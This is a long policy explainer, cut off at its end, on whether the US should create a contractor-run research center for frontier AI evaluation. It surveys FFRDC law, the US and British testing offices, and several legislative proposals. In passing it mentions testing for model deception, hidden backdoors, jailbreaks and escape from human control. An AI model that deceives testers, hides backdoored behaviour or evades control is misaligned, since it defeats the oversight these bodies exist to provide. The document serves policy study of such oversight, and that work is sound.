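# The case for and against a dedicated federally funded research center for AI evaluation and safety

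## What a federally funded research center is, and who tests frontier AI for governments now

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a research organization that a US government agency pays for under a long-term agreement and an outside contractor runs. The contractor may be a university, a nonprofit or a company, and the center's staff work for the contractor, not the government. Examples include Los Alamos National Laboratory and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA.

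Since 2023, governments have also tested frontier AI models, the most capable models at a given time. These tests, called evaluations, measure what a model can do (such as help someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network), how it behaves, or how well its safeguards prevent misuse. In the United States and Britain, small offices of civil servants do most of this work. The American office is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The British office is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Several American proposals would instead give some or all of the work to a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). Whether that would improve testing depends on details of the FFRDC's legal form, such as what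 staff may earn and who can cancel a test.

### The legal definition

The rules for FFRDCs are part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs how federal agencies buy goods and services. An agency doesn't need a special act of Congress to set up a center. *FFRDCs*, a primer from MITRE, a nonprofit that operates several centers, explains that the agency uses the same contracting authority it uses to buy anything else.

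From 1990 the FAR's rules on FFRDCs were in section 35.017, and most writing on the subject still cites that number. In 2025 the FAR Council, the interagency body that writes the regulation, began posting rewritten parts for agencies to adopt ahead of formal rulemaking. The rewritten Part 35, published under the heading *FAR Overhaul*, puts the FFRDC rules in subpart 35.4, sections 35.401 to 35.409. The law firm Wiley, in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), reports that virtually all agencies have adopted the rewritten parts. It adds that the council formally proposed the new Part 35 on September 18, 2026, with comments due by October 19 and no date for a final rule. An agency founding a center this winter would therefore probably work from subpart 35.4, even though the permanent regulation has not yet changed.

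The substance has hardly changed. In both versions, an FFRDC exists to meet a special long-term research or development need that existing government staff and contractors cannot meet "as effectively". A sponsor would therefore have to show only that CAISSI and ordinary contractors would test frontier models less well than the new center, not that CAISSI is incapable of testing them. The need must also be long-term, which rules out setting up a center for a single round of tests.

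In return for serving that need, the center gets broader access than ordinary contractors to government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary information, and to government employees, facilities and equipment. It must act objectively and independently in the public interest, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest (outside interests that could bias its work or give it an unfair advantage), and disclose its affairs fully to the agency that funds it.

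Under the new wording, centers also "must not" use their privileged access to compete with private firms. The older wording stated that such competition was "not the Government's intent." A center may still take work from other agencies when the private sector cannot do it, and the ban does not cover the other businesses of the center's parent organization. The ban gives a company less reason to fear showing its data to a center, because the center cannot become a competitor. This arrangement looks attractive for AI testing, but nothing in subpart 35.4 requires an AI developer to hand over a model. The special access is a term of the relationship between a center and the government, and a company that wants to keep its unreleased model private is not part of that relationship.

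### Sponsor, agreement, operator, task, review

If the Department of Commerce, which includes NIST, created an AI testing center, it would be the center's sponsor, meaning it would fund the center, monitor it and be responsible for its overall use. Several agencies can share a center if one agrees to be the primary sponsor. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Social Security Administration jointly sponsor one today.

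To found an FFRDC, a sponsor must, among other conditions, ensure that the government has enough expertise of its own to evaluate the center's work. Commerce therefore could not dissolve CAISI and buy the same competence from a contractor unless it found people elsewhere in government who could judge the contractor's work. On this reading, an FFRDC supplements an in-government institute, or at least a remnant of one.

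The sponsor and the center then sign a sponsoring agreement. It runs for at most five years and the sponsor can renew it, after a review, for up to five years at a time. Under *FAR Overhaul* the agreement, or the agency's own policies, must cover at least:

- the purpose of the center;
- how the relationship would end, including who owns the buildings and equipment;
- what happens to any earnings the center retains;
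- the ban on competing for federal contracts, other than contracts to operate an FFRDC;
- whether the center may work for anyone besides its sponsor, and on what terms.

The last item could matter a good deal for AI, because the Department of Homeland Security or the Department of Energy might also want models tested, and they could place work at a Commerce center only if Commerce allowed it.

The operator is the organization that runs the center, either as its whole business or as a separate unit within it. The FAR allows industrial firms to be operators, but MITRE notes that nonprofits run the overwhelming majority of centers and that the Department of Defense accepts only nonprofits.

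The sponsor pays for research through contracts and task statements, separately from the sponsoring agreement, and each task must fit the center's purpose, mission, general scope or special competency. Congress commonly caps total staff-years, so a sponsor with more questions than the center can handle has to choose among them. At the Department of Defense, the primary sponsor approves every piece of work before it goes on contract. The sponsor therefore has a great deal of say over which questions a center studies, even though the staff may be independent in how they reach their findings.

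Before renewing, the sponsor must carry out a comprehensive review of whether the center is still needed, whether another source could meet the need, how well the center has kept its objectivity, expertise and ability to respond quickly, and whether its managers control costs. The head of the sponsoring agency then decides whether to renew. An agency head who still wants the center but is unhappy with its operator can open a competition for a new operator. If the agency no longer needs the center, it must phase the center out unless another agency takes it over. A center can be renewed for decades. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has run under the same contract since 1964, according to Gallo (2026), in the Congressional Research Service report *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*.

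### Types and scale

The Department of Defense sorts FFRDCs into three types, and the National Science Foundation, which keeps the government's master list, uses the same scheme.

| Type | Main work | Number of centers, February 2026 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development laboratory | Develops and prototypes new technology, and passes it on to industry | 26 | Lincoln Laboratory, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs for the Department of Defense |
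| Study and analysis center | Gives independent analysis and advice on policy and strategy | 10 | Center for Naval Analyses, which advises the Navy |
| System engineering and integration center | Helps an agency specify, choose, test and verify complex systems | 5 | The Aerospace Corporation's center for military space programs |

An AI testing center would span more than one row. Checking a finished model against a list of dangerous capabilities resembles the testing and verification that system engineering centers do. But the methods are immature, and working out how to measure a model's ability to deceive its testers, for example, is laboratory research. A sponsor would have to decide whether it mainly wanted testing or research, because the FAR requires a mission clear enough to distinguish the center's work from that of other organizations.

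Gallo counts 41 centers, sponsored or co-sponsored by 12 agencies. The Department of Energy has 16, the Department of Defense 10, the National Science Foundation 5, Homeland Security 3, and Health and Human Services 2. NIST has one, a cybersecurity center run by MITRE. The federal government funded over $31 billion of research and development at these centers in fiscal 2024, which was 17% of all federally financed research and development, up from 5% in fiscal 1953. The number of centers has fallen from a peak of 74 in 1969, according to MITRE.

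Work at FFRDCs has become more applied, so testing commercial AI models would fit in. Between fiscal 2007 and fiscal 2024, basic research fell from 38% to 21% of federally funded work at FFRDCs, while applied research rose from 25% to 40%.

### Wartime origins, national laboratories and university centers

Federally funded research centers date back to the Second World War, when the government needed scientists quickly and civil-service rules made it hard to hire and keep them. The laboratories at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge began as part of the Manhattan Project. In 1947 the Air Force created RAND, which MITRE regards as the first true FFRDC. Lincoln Laboratory followed in 1951, growing out of MIT's Radiation Laboratory, which had worked on radar during the war. During the Cold War, officials wanted to keep such groups together, outside the civil service and away from market pressures.

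Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) were called Federal Contract Research Centers until November 1967, when the chairman of the Federal Council for Science and Technology sent agencies a memorandum with the present name and a list of criteria. A center had to get at least 70% of its funding from the federal government, usually from one agency, and have an average annual budget of at least $500,000. A 1984 policy letter revised the rules, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) incorporated them in 1990. Gallo still cites flexibility in pay and recruitment as a reason for having FFRDCs, since many federal restrictions do not apply to contractors.

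Most laboratories with the title "national laboratory" have the legal form of an FFRDC. The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, and contractors run 16 of them as FFRDCs. The department itself runs the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, with a staff that includes federal employees. A proposal to put AI testing in a national laboratory is therefore usually a proposal to use an existing FFRDC, which already has a sponsor, an operator and a contract. That could save a lot of work, but it also means accepting the mission and working practices of a laboratory founded for another purpose.

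University affiliated research centers (UARCs) resemble FFRDCs in having a long-term relationship with a sponsor, access to sensitive information and a duty to avoid conflicts of interest. There are 15, each sponsored by a military service, agency or component of the Department of Defense. Unlike an FFRDC, a UARC must belong to a university and have education as part of its mission, and it has more freedom to compete for public and private contracts. Oversight is also looser, since the component that sponsors a UARC supervises both its policy and its contracts. In fiscal 2023, federal obligations to a single UARC ranged from $355,000 to $963 million. A center can change from one form to the other, as the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University did when it went from FFRDC to UARC. For AI testing, the freedom to compete would be a drawback, because a promise never to compete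 with developers is one of the main things a center could offer them.

### The American institute: CAISSI

CAISSI has had three names in about three years. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and NIST (2025) confirmed in a staff presentation that it would remain within the agency. The current name most likely follows from a September 2026 executive order in which President Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Recent NIST documents use "SI" for what older ones called "AI".

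The office's mandate has changed more than its location. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main government contact for testing and joint research on commercial systems. Its staff write guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems and help companies develop voluntary standards. They also sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Classified testing involves other agencies and rules, including Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which concerns models with advanced cyber capabilities.

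Much of CAISI's mandate concerns foreign competition. It assesses how American and adversary systems compare, how far foreign systems have spread, and whether adversaries' systems contain backdoors or other hidden behavior. It coordinates evaluations with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. It also does diplomatic work that has little in common with testing models, representing the United States abroad against foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome.

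According to NIST, CAISI assessed the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 in 2026 and agreed to support evaluation in federal purchasing at the General Services Administration. It also issued a draft guide on measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives a person attempting a task. Both Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so CAISI didn't need the developers' permission to test them. It does need permission to test an unreleased American model, because its agreements with developers are voluntary. A contractor-run center with the same agreements would need permission too.

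The office formally reports through NIST to the Secretary of Commerce. During 2026, White House officials became increasingly involved in running it, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) and an Associated Press investigation published by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026).

Figures for CAISI's budget vary widely because they describe different things. NIST as a whole received $1.847 billion for fiscal 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's summary. Congress directed "no less than $55,000,000" of that to NIST's research and measurement science on AI, and "up to $10,000,000" to expanding that work through the center, according to the explanatory statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ. The $55 million is therefore a minimum for all of NIST's AI work. Press accounts give $10 million as the figure for CAISI, but that is a maximum, and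 the center could receive less. Because the money is for expanding NIST's efforts, the wording also leaves room for CAISI to draw on other NIST funds, so its total spending may be higher than the earmark.

Either way, the sum is small, about half of one percent of NIST's appropriation. ABC News (2026), in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, calls the division "tiny". The 41 FFRDCs share $31 billion, an average of roughly $760 million each, although a few giant nuclear laboratories raise that average and a new testing center would start far below it.

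### The British institute: UK AISI

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, under a minister. It grew out of a government taskforce with £100 million in initial funding, became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its staff test frontier models for dangerous chemical, biological and cyber capabilities, try to break the models' safeguards, study whether models could escape human control, and fund outside research on AI safety. It is not a regulator and, like CAISI, depends on developers' cooperation for access to models before release. The two offices have tested models jointly.

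The main difference between UK AISI and CAISI is funding. By 2025 UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, several times CAISI's earmark, in a country with a much smaller economy. This weakens the argument that the US needs an FFRDC to test AI on a larger scale. If an institute inside government can be that large, CAISI's size reflects what Congress and successive administrations have chosen to spend, and a contractor-run center would depend on the same appropriators. A better argument for an FFRDC has to rest on what its legal form changes, such as salaries outside the civil-service scale or distance from ministers and agency heads.

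The case for a center also has to show that a contractor-run organization would do particular tasks better than civil servants with the same money and the same voluntary access to models. CAISI's mandate ranges from writing test methods to representing the United States abroad, and there is no reason to expect one kind of organization to be best at all of it.

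## Proposals for a dedicated AI testing laboratory, 2023 to 2026

Calls for a dedicated AI safety laboratory are slightly older than the government institutes that now test models. In May 2023 Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, published an essay in Politico calling for a "Manhattan Project for AI safety". Under his proposal, which never became a program, the government would bring the leading AI companies together to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules. It would also build high-security data centers with no connection to outside networks, probably under the Department of Energy, and require companies to train and test their riskiest models there.

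A month later the Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's think tank, proposed a national laboratory called Sentinel. Its researchers would study and test advanced AI and supply the expertise for a British regulator and, in time, an international one. The institute reasoned that any regulator would also have to do research, because nobody yet knew how to control advanced AI. Britain later set up UK AISI, which does much of the research and testing planned for Sentinel but employs civil servants and does not regulate AI.

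The American proposals since then differ mainly in who would do the testing: a new contractor-run center, existing FFRDCs, a larger CAISI or, in several recent bills, private auditors.

### A National AI Laboratory at the Department of Commerce

The fullest plan for a new FFRDC is the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. The Federation is a nonprofit that publishes policy proposals by many authors, some of which compete with each other. This one responds to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which nearly two fifths of the recommendations involve Commerce. Commerce would sponsor the laboratory, which would have four missions:

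- **Science of AI.** Researchers would develop measurements that predict how a model will perform on real tasks, and would study how models work internally and how to control them.
- **Standards.** The laboratory would turn those measurements into benchmarks and help the United States get them adopted abroad.
- **Security.** Staff would test American and foreign models for hidden backdoors, leaks of sensitive data and weakness to "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. They would also check whether attackers could extract dangerous information, for example about biological weapons.
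- **Export controls.** Staff would work out whether a model or a chip has capabilities that might justify restricting its export.

The laboratory would also evaluate new models regularly, help update purchasing guidelines for federal agencies, and respond quickly to urgent security problems.

CAISSI already does some of this work, so the laboratory would mostly add capacity, along with a basic research program that might attract scientists who want to publish. The Federation wants that capacity outside the civil service because federal hiring rules and pay limits would slow CAISSI's growth.

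Export promotion fits less easily with the rest. Foreign buyers might discount a favorable test result for an American model if the laboratory's sponsor was also trying to sell that model abroad. CAISI has the same problem because it is also part of Commerce.

The smaller of the two versions the Federation describes is a prototype called the Testbed for AI Competitiveness and Knowledge. It would employ dozens of researchers and support staff and might cost "a few tens of millions of dollars per year", about as much as the cybersecurity center that MITRE runs for NIST. It could not cover all four missions, but it could start sooner and show whether the idea worked.

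The only guide to the full laboratory's cost is a comparison with the Software Engineering Institute, a defense FFRDC at Carnegie Mellon University that has about 700 staff and $130 million a year. That is roughly $186,000 per employee, including all overhead. A laboratory that paid AI researchers close to industry rates would employ far fewer than 700 people for the same money.

The laboratory would mostly experiment on models that others had already trained. The Federation expects the computing for this work to cost millions of dollars a year, depending on the size of the effort, whereas training an industry-scale model from scratch can cost tens or hundreds of millions.

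The plan names no operator but notes that many universities and nonprofits have relevant expertise, including nonprofits that specialize in measuring AI. It gives the laboratory no legal power over developers, so staff would need developers' permission to test unreleased models, as CAISI does. The staff could try to build industry agreement on how to test new models for security problems.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that CAISSI oversee the laboratory, to meet the requirement that the government have enough expertise of its own to judge a center's work. The two would exchange information and staff often. The Federation cites an expert panel assembled by the Institute for Defense Analyses, whose members thought that the best sponsors set research objectives and let laboratories choose the projects and methods.

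An office of CAISI's present size would find it hard to supervise the laboratory well. CAISI's earmark is at most $10 million, and the laboratory would have perhaps thirteen times as much. The laboratory could also hire away the staff meant to check its work. The Federation does recommend expanding CAISI at the same time and creating a nonprofit foundation to raise private money for NIST, so the whole plan would cost more than the laboratory's own budget.

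To set up the laboratory, Commerce would also have to show that existing sources could not meet the need as effectively. The Federation argues that the Software Engineering Institute works on defense problems, that MITRE's center at NIST covers only security, and that national laboratories such as Los Alamos mainly use AI for scientific discovery. The plan called for Commerce to set up the laboratory within two years, but neither the department nor any member of Congress appears to have pursued the proposal.

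### Existing defense centers as assessors

Another proposal from the Federation of American Scientists relies on centers that already exist. Mingyan (Iris) Liu, a policy fellow, made the case in October 2026 in the federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which also appears in its *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). The proposal concerns Executive Order 14409, under which several agencies develop classified benchmarks for the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The government asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before they release them to selected partners.

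Liu objects that the NSA both helps set the threshold and decides which models have crossed it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. A false positive would delay a developer's release for no security benefit, and a false negative would allow a dangerous model to be released without safeguards. Developers cannot see the classified benchmarks or check that officials apply them evenly, so they may have little reason to take part in a voluntary scheme.

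Liu would have the Department of Defense assign the testing to FFRDCs under agreements already in force, and names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and the Software Engineering Institute. The process would have five steps:

1. The agencies named in the order write the classified benchmarks.
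2. A developer volunteers a model, the Department of Defense issues a task order to a suitable center, and the developer gives that center access under confidentiality and security protections.
3. The center tests the model in an isolated computing environment and keeps full logs.
4. The center sends its sponsor a classified report that rates the model on each standard as "exceeds threshold", "undetermined" or "does not exceed threshold".
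5. The NSA director makes the final decision.

The model for this is FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors test a service and agency officials decide whether to accept the risk. Liu suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, pending a formal estimate, and would accept a smaller one-year pilot.

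The centers would be independent of AI companies, which do not fund them, but less independent of the government. The Department of Defense sponsors all four centers, and the NSA, which is part of the department, sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses. An assessor that relies on an agency for its budget can catch technical errors but may find it harder to tell that agency it has drawn the line in the wrong place.

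The plan is also narrower than the National AI Laboratory. It covers the cyber capabilities in the executive order, but not biological risks or the danger of models escaping human control. However, it needs no new institution and probably no new law.

### The Energy Department route

The Department of Energy is an obvious alternative to Commerce because it has supercomputers, weapons scientists and national laboratories. The most modest proposal to involve it is the Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act. The original version directed NIST and the Energy Department to develop testbeds, which are controlled facilities for trying out AI systems (Office of Sen. Luján, *TEST AI Act One Pager*, 2023). A bipartisan group of five senators introduced a new version in May 2025 (Office of Sen. Durbin, 2025).

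Under the 2025 bill, NIST would run a pilot program to build testbeds and use them to develop measurement standards. It would sign an agreement with the Energy Department to use its resources (PolicySoup, *TEST AI Act of 2025*, 2025). The program would cover AI systems that federal agencies use, so it would not reach most frontier models before release. It would give NIST no power over developers. The bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026.

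The Department of Energy's own AI initiatives have been much larger, but testing has not been their main purpose. In 2024 the department proposed the Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology program, and Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill that would have authorized about $2.4 billion a year for it. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. Lewis Brisbois' *Genesis Mission* (2025) describes it as combining federal scientific datasets, supercomputers and national laboratory research into a single platform. NIST joined in August 2026 with two projects, which it is running through its centers for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure rather than its model-testing office (NIST, 2026). The mission aims to use AI for science, but the same laboratories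 and machines could serve a testing program.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Developers of advanced systems would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data, details of the model's design, and model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). A developer that refused could not release its system, even as open source, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

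The testing would be partly classified. The program would use testers who match the skill of sophisticated real-world attackers, arrange independent assessments where feasible, and give each developer a formal report. The Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year. Under the bill, the program would also have to develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, up to and including nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

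Despite these penalties, a developer that takes part in the program and supplies what the department requests may release its model even if the test results are poor. The bill places the program "within the Department of Energy" without naming an operator. Most of the department's technical experts work for the contractors that run its laboratories, so FFRDC staff would probably do much of the testing.

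S. 2938 therefore has the legal power that the National AI Laboratory lacks, but Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) points out that the bill provides no new funding. The article also reports that Marsha Blackburn, who chairs a Commerce Committee subcommittee, became a cosponsor in March 2026. According to the article, her support might be enough to get the bill considered, but industry opposition could still stop it. As of June, Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) listed no action since the bill's referral to committee in September 2025.

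### A larger institute inside government

Other proposals would give CAISI more money and more responsibilities but keep its staff in the civil service. The most ambitious is "CAISI+", which a fellow proposed in the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. CAISI+ would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and deceptive behavior, assess emergencies, and fund and conduct research on AI safety and security.

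The emergency role would change the office most. By law, its director would become the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council, and could call urgent meetings of senior officials and submit threat assessments for the president's daily intelligence briefing. A contractor running an FFRDC can advise its sponsor but could hardly fill this role, because only a senior official can summon other senior officials to a meeting.

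CAISI+ would cost $155-275 million to set up and $67-155 million a year to run, largely because it would need its own highly secure computing facility. It would employ 80 to 150 technical staff. The proposal would authorize it for five years, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, would review it after three. The White House would study whether CAISI+ needed authority to demand access to models, require incident reports or issue subpoenas, and would then report to Congress.

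CAISI+ works out at around $800,000 to $1 million a year per technical employee, including computing and all other costs, compared with $186,000 per employee at the Software Engineering Institute. The two organizations do different work and the counts cover different kinds of staff, but the gap is large enough to suggest that $130 million would buy a much smaller National AI Laboratory than the comparison with the institute implies. It also suggests that running costs depend more on security and computing than on whether the staff are civil servants.

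In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, called for at least $84 million a year for CAISSI. It had earlier recommended the same sum, with a staff of 184. IFP treats this figure as a minimum because the government would need far more capacity to manage a period when AI systems automate AI research. It also cites a recommendation of $50-100 million from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration.

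IFP considers CAISSI's autonomy and way of working more important than its size. It wants CAISSI to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, place staff inside AI companies, and organize a group of outside evaluators. CAISSI could also sign contracts with the companies, for example to subsidize computing for their safety teams. Such subsidies would need care, because an office that funds a company's safety work has an interest in reporting that the money worked. IFP would use FFRDCs only to help write and test guidelines for protecting model weights from theft.

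At least one frontier developer also favors a stronger CAISSI. The developer's June 2026 blueprint, which the Institute for Security and Technology reproduces with annotations in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would make CAISSI the government's premier institution for evaluating frontier models. It would also write several state AI laws into federal law and then bar states from passing their own.

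### Bills on CAISSI and private auditors

Congress has mostly pursued options within government. In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* (2024), a bill that would have placed the office in the Commerce Department, but it lapsed when the session ended two weeks later.

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish CAISSI in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more money but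 did not want to endanger the bill.

Obernolte offered and then withdrew a second amendment that would have removed a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. By loosening CAISSI's hiring rules, Congress could remove part of the reason for creating an FFRDC outside government. However, the bill's $20 million was less than a quarter of IFP's minimum, and appropriators could provide less because an authorization only permits spending.

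Obernolte was meanwhile working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act. It too would establish CAISSI in law, with a director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). But private firms would do much of the auditing. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that CAISSI would license "independent verification organizations" to audit developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The draft was controversial because it would also override many state AI laws for three years.

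On July 23 the two representatives and four colleagues introduced the frontier-AI part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows the bill pending in committee. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), this version would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license the auditors and receive incident reports.

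Three stronger texts were on the table by early December, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. All three would put a new regulator in Commerce, set up a testing regime and allow the government to block dangerous models. They differ in who would do the testing:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte has not formally joined, relies on independent verification organizations and sets no binding federal safety standards.
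- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent organizations, but a developer would need a license to release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. CAISSI could also require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

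None of these bills relies on a new FFRDC. In Congress, the main alternative to testing by civil servants is now private auditing. The White House is moving in the same direction. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

Private auditors are less independent than an FFRDC would be, because a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can also replace it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes addressing this with an independent body that would accredit and fund evaluators. If such a body worked, it would provide some of the independence that supporters of an FFRDC want, without a new laboratory.

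### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who would test | Main tasks | Money | Power over developers | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Laboratory | New Commerce FFRDC, operator not chosen | Measurement, standards, security, export controls | Tens of millions of dollars a year for the prototype; the full version compared with a $130 million institute | None | Policy memo |
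| Defense centers as assessors | Four existing defense FFRDCs | Checking models against classified cyber benchmarks | $30-75 million in the first year, then $20-50 million a year | None | Policy memo |
| TEST AI Act | NIST, with the Energy Department | Testbeds for AI that federal agencies use | Shares Energy Department resources | None | In Senate committee |
| S. 2938 | Energy Department | Mandatory testing, plan for permanent oversight | No new funding | Must take part and hand over materials; fines of at least $1 million a day | In Senate committee |
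| CAISI+ | Enlarged CAISSI | Testing, emergency assessments, research | $67-155 million a year, plus $155-275 million to set up | For the White House to study | Policy memo |
| IFP plan | Enlarged CAISSI | Testing, advice, staff inside companies | At least $84 million a year | Mainly contracts and cooperation | Policy report |
| House Science Committee bill | CAISSI, established in law | Existing work of the office | $20 million a year authorized | No new powers reported | Approved by committee, June 2026 |
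| FRONTIER Act | Private auditors under a Commerce official | Audits, incident reports | – | Audits and reporting; blocking power in the revised version | July version in House committees; revised version released |
| MONITOR Act | Private auditors | Tests before licensing | – | License needed for release | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Tests before release or internal use | – | Safety standards, limits on capability growth, power to block release | Discussion draft |

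None of the proposals has become law, and only the House Science Committee's bill has cleared a committee. Bills not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then take control of Congress, and Senator Maria Cantwell would be in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, which has both the TEST AI Act and S. 2938. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, released principles for AI legislation in October that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

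## The cybersecurity research center that MITRE runs for NIST

NIST already sponsors one FFRDC, the National Cybersecurity FFRDC, which MITRE has run since 2014. It is the closest template for an AI testing center at Commerce because it has the same parent department, works with commercial technology companies and has recently taken on some AI projects. It is also small. Gallo lists $23.6 million of federally funded research spending there in fiscal 2024, the third-lowest among the 41 centers.

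The FFRDC supports the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a NIST center in Rockville, Maryland, that shows businesses how to protect their data and networks with products already on the market. NIST set up the NCCoE in February 2012 with the state and Montgomery County. Federal employees manage it and set its research agenda, while MITRE supplies engineering and project management and helps run the building. NIST's *Proposed Establishment of a Federally Funded Research and Development Center* included even custodial work and control of physical access in the contractor's planned duties.

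### Why NIST chose an FFRDC

NIST had to defend the proposed center publicly before it could hire anyone to run it. In *Proposed Establishment of a Federally Funded Research and Development Center* (2014), NIST responded to 46 commenters, three of whom opposed the center. Two commenters said that hundreds of private firms could do the work. NIST agreed that such firms might have the skills, but thought they would be less objective because they seek profit and future contracts. The operator might also see many competing companies' intellectual property, so NIST wanted one that had nothing to gain from it.

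Another commenter asked why NIST couldn't use an existing FFRDC. NIST reviewed all 40 and found only one with cybersecurity in its mission, the Software Engineering Institute. NIST decided the institute's mission and staff were too narrowly focused for the NCCoE's work with industry.

Much of this reasoning could apply to an AI testing center, which would also see the secrets of rival companies. But NIST was comparing an FFRDC with commercial contractors. Civil servants don't compete with AI developers either, so objectivity is no reason to prefer an FFRDC to NIST's own AI testing office. NIST's other argument, that an FFRDC can assemble scientists and engineers quickly, is more useful to supporters of an AI center.

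### The contract and the money

MITRE works under an "indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity" contract, which fixes the terms and a maximum value but lets NIST decide how much work to order. AFCEA's *Agency Seeking Advanced Input* described a draft with a maximum of $400 million for the first five years. The final contract allows up to $5 billion over 25 years, with a five-year base period and four five-year options. MITRE won it in a competition that drew three bids.

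The center is much smaller than the contract's ceiling suggests. HigherGov's *DOCSB134114CQ0010*, a record in a commercial database of federal contracts, shows that NIST had committed about $230 million by March 2025, after more than ten years. That is 5% of the ceiling, or around $22 million a year.

| Measure | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum value of the contract | $5 billion | 25 years from 2014 |
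| First three task orders | $29.2 million | Two to five years from 2014 |
| Total committed | About $230 million | September 2014 to March 2025 |
| Federally funded research spending | $23.6 million | Fiscal 2024 |
| Task order for AI in infrastructure security | $9.9 million | One year from October 2025 |

Much of the early money went to running the center. SAM Daily's *NIST/NCCoE Establishment of a Federally Funded Research and Development Center* (2014) gives ceiling prices for the first three orders: $6.1 million for solving problems in particular industries, $5.5 million for solving problems that many industries share, and $17.6 million for operations management and facilities planning. The third order was 60% of the total, although it ran for five years and the others for only two.

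About three quarters of the money whose source HigherGov records came from NIST's main research appropriation. About a fifth came from NIST's working capital fund, which it uses largely for work that others pay for.

Staff numbers are harder to determine. HigherGov estimates that the $9.9 million AI order would support 52 full-time workers, or about $190,000 each including overhead. At that rate, the center's fiscal 2024 spending would have paid for roughly 125 people. HigherGov probably used a formula rather than payroll data, so its estimate is rough.

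### How NIST and other agencies order work

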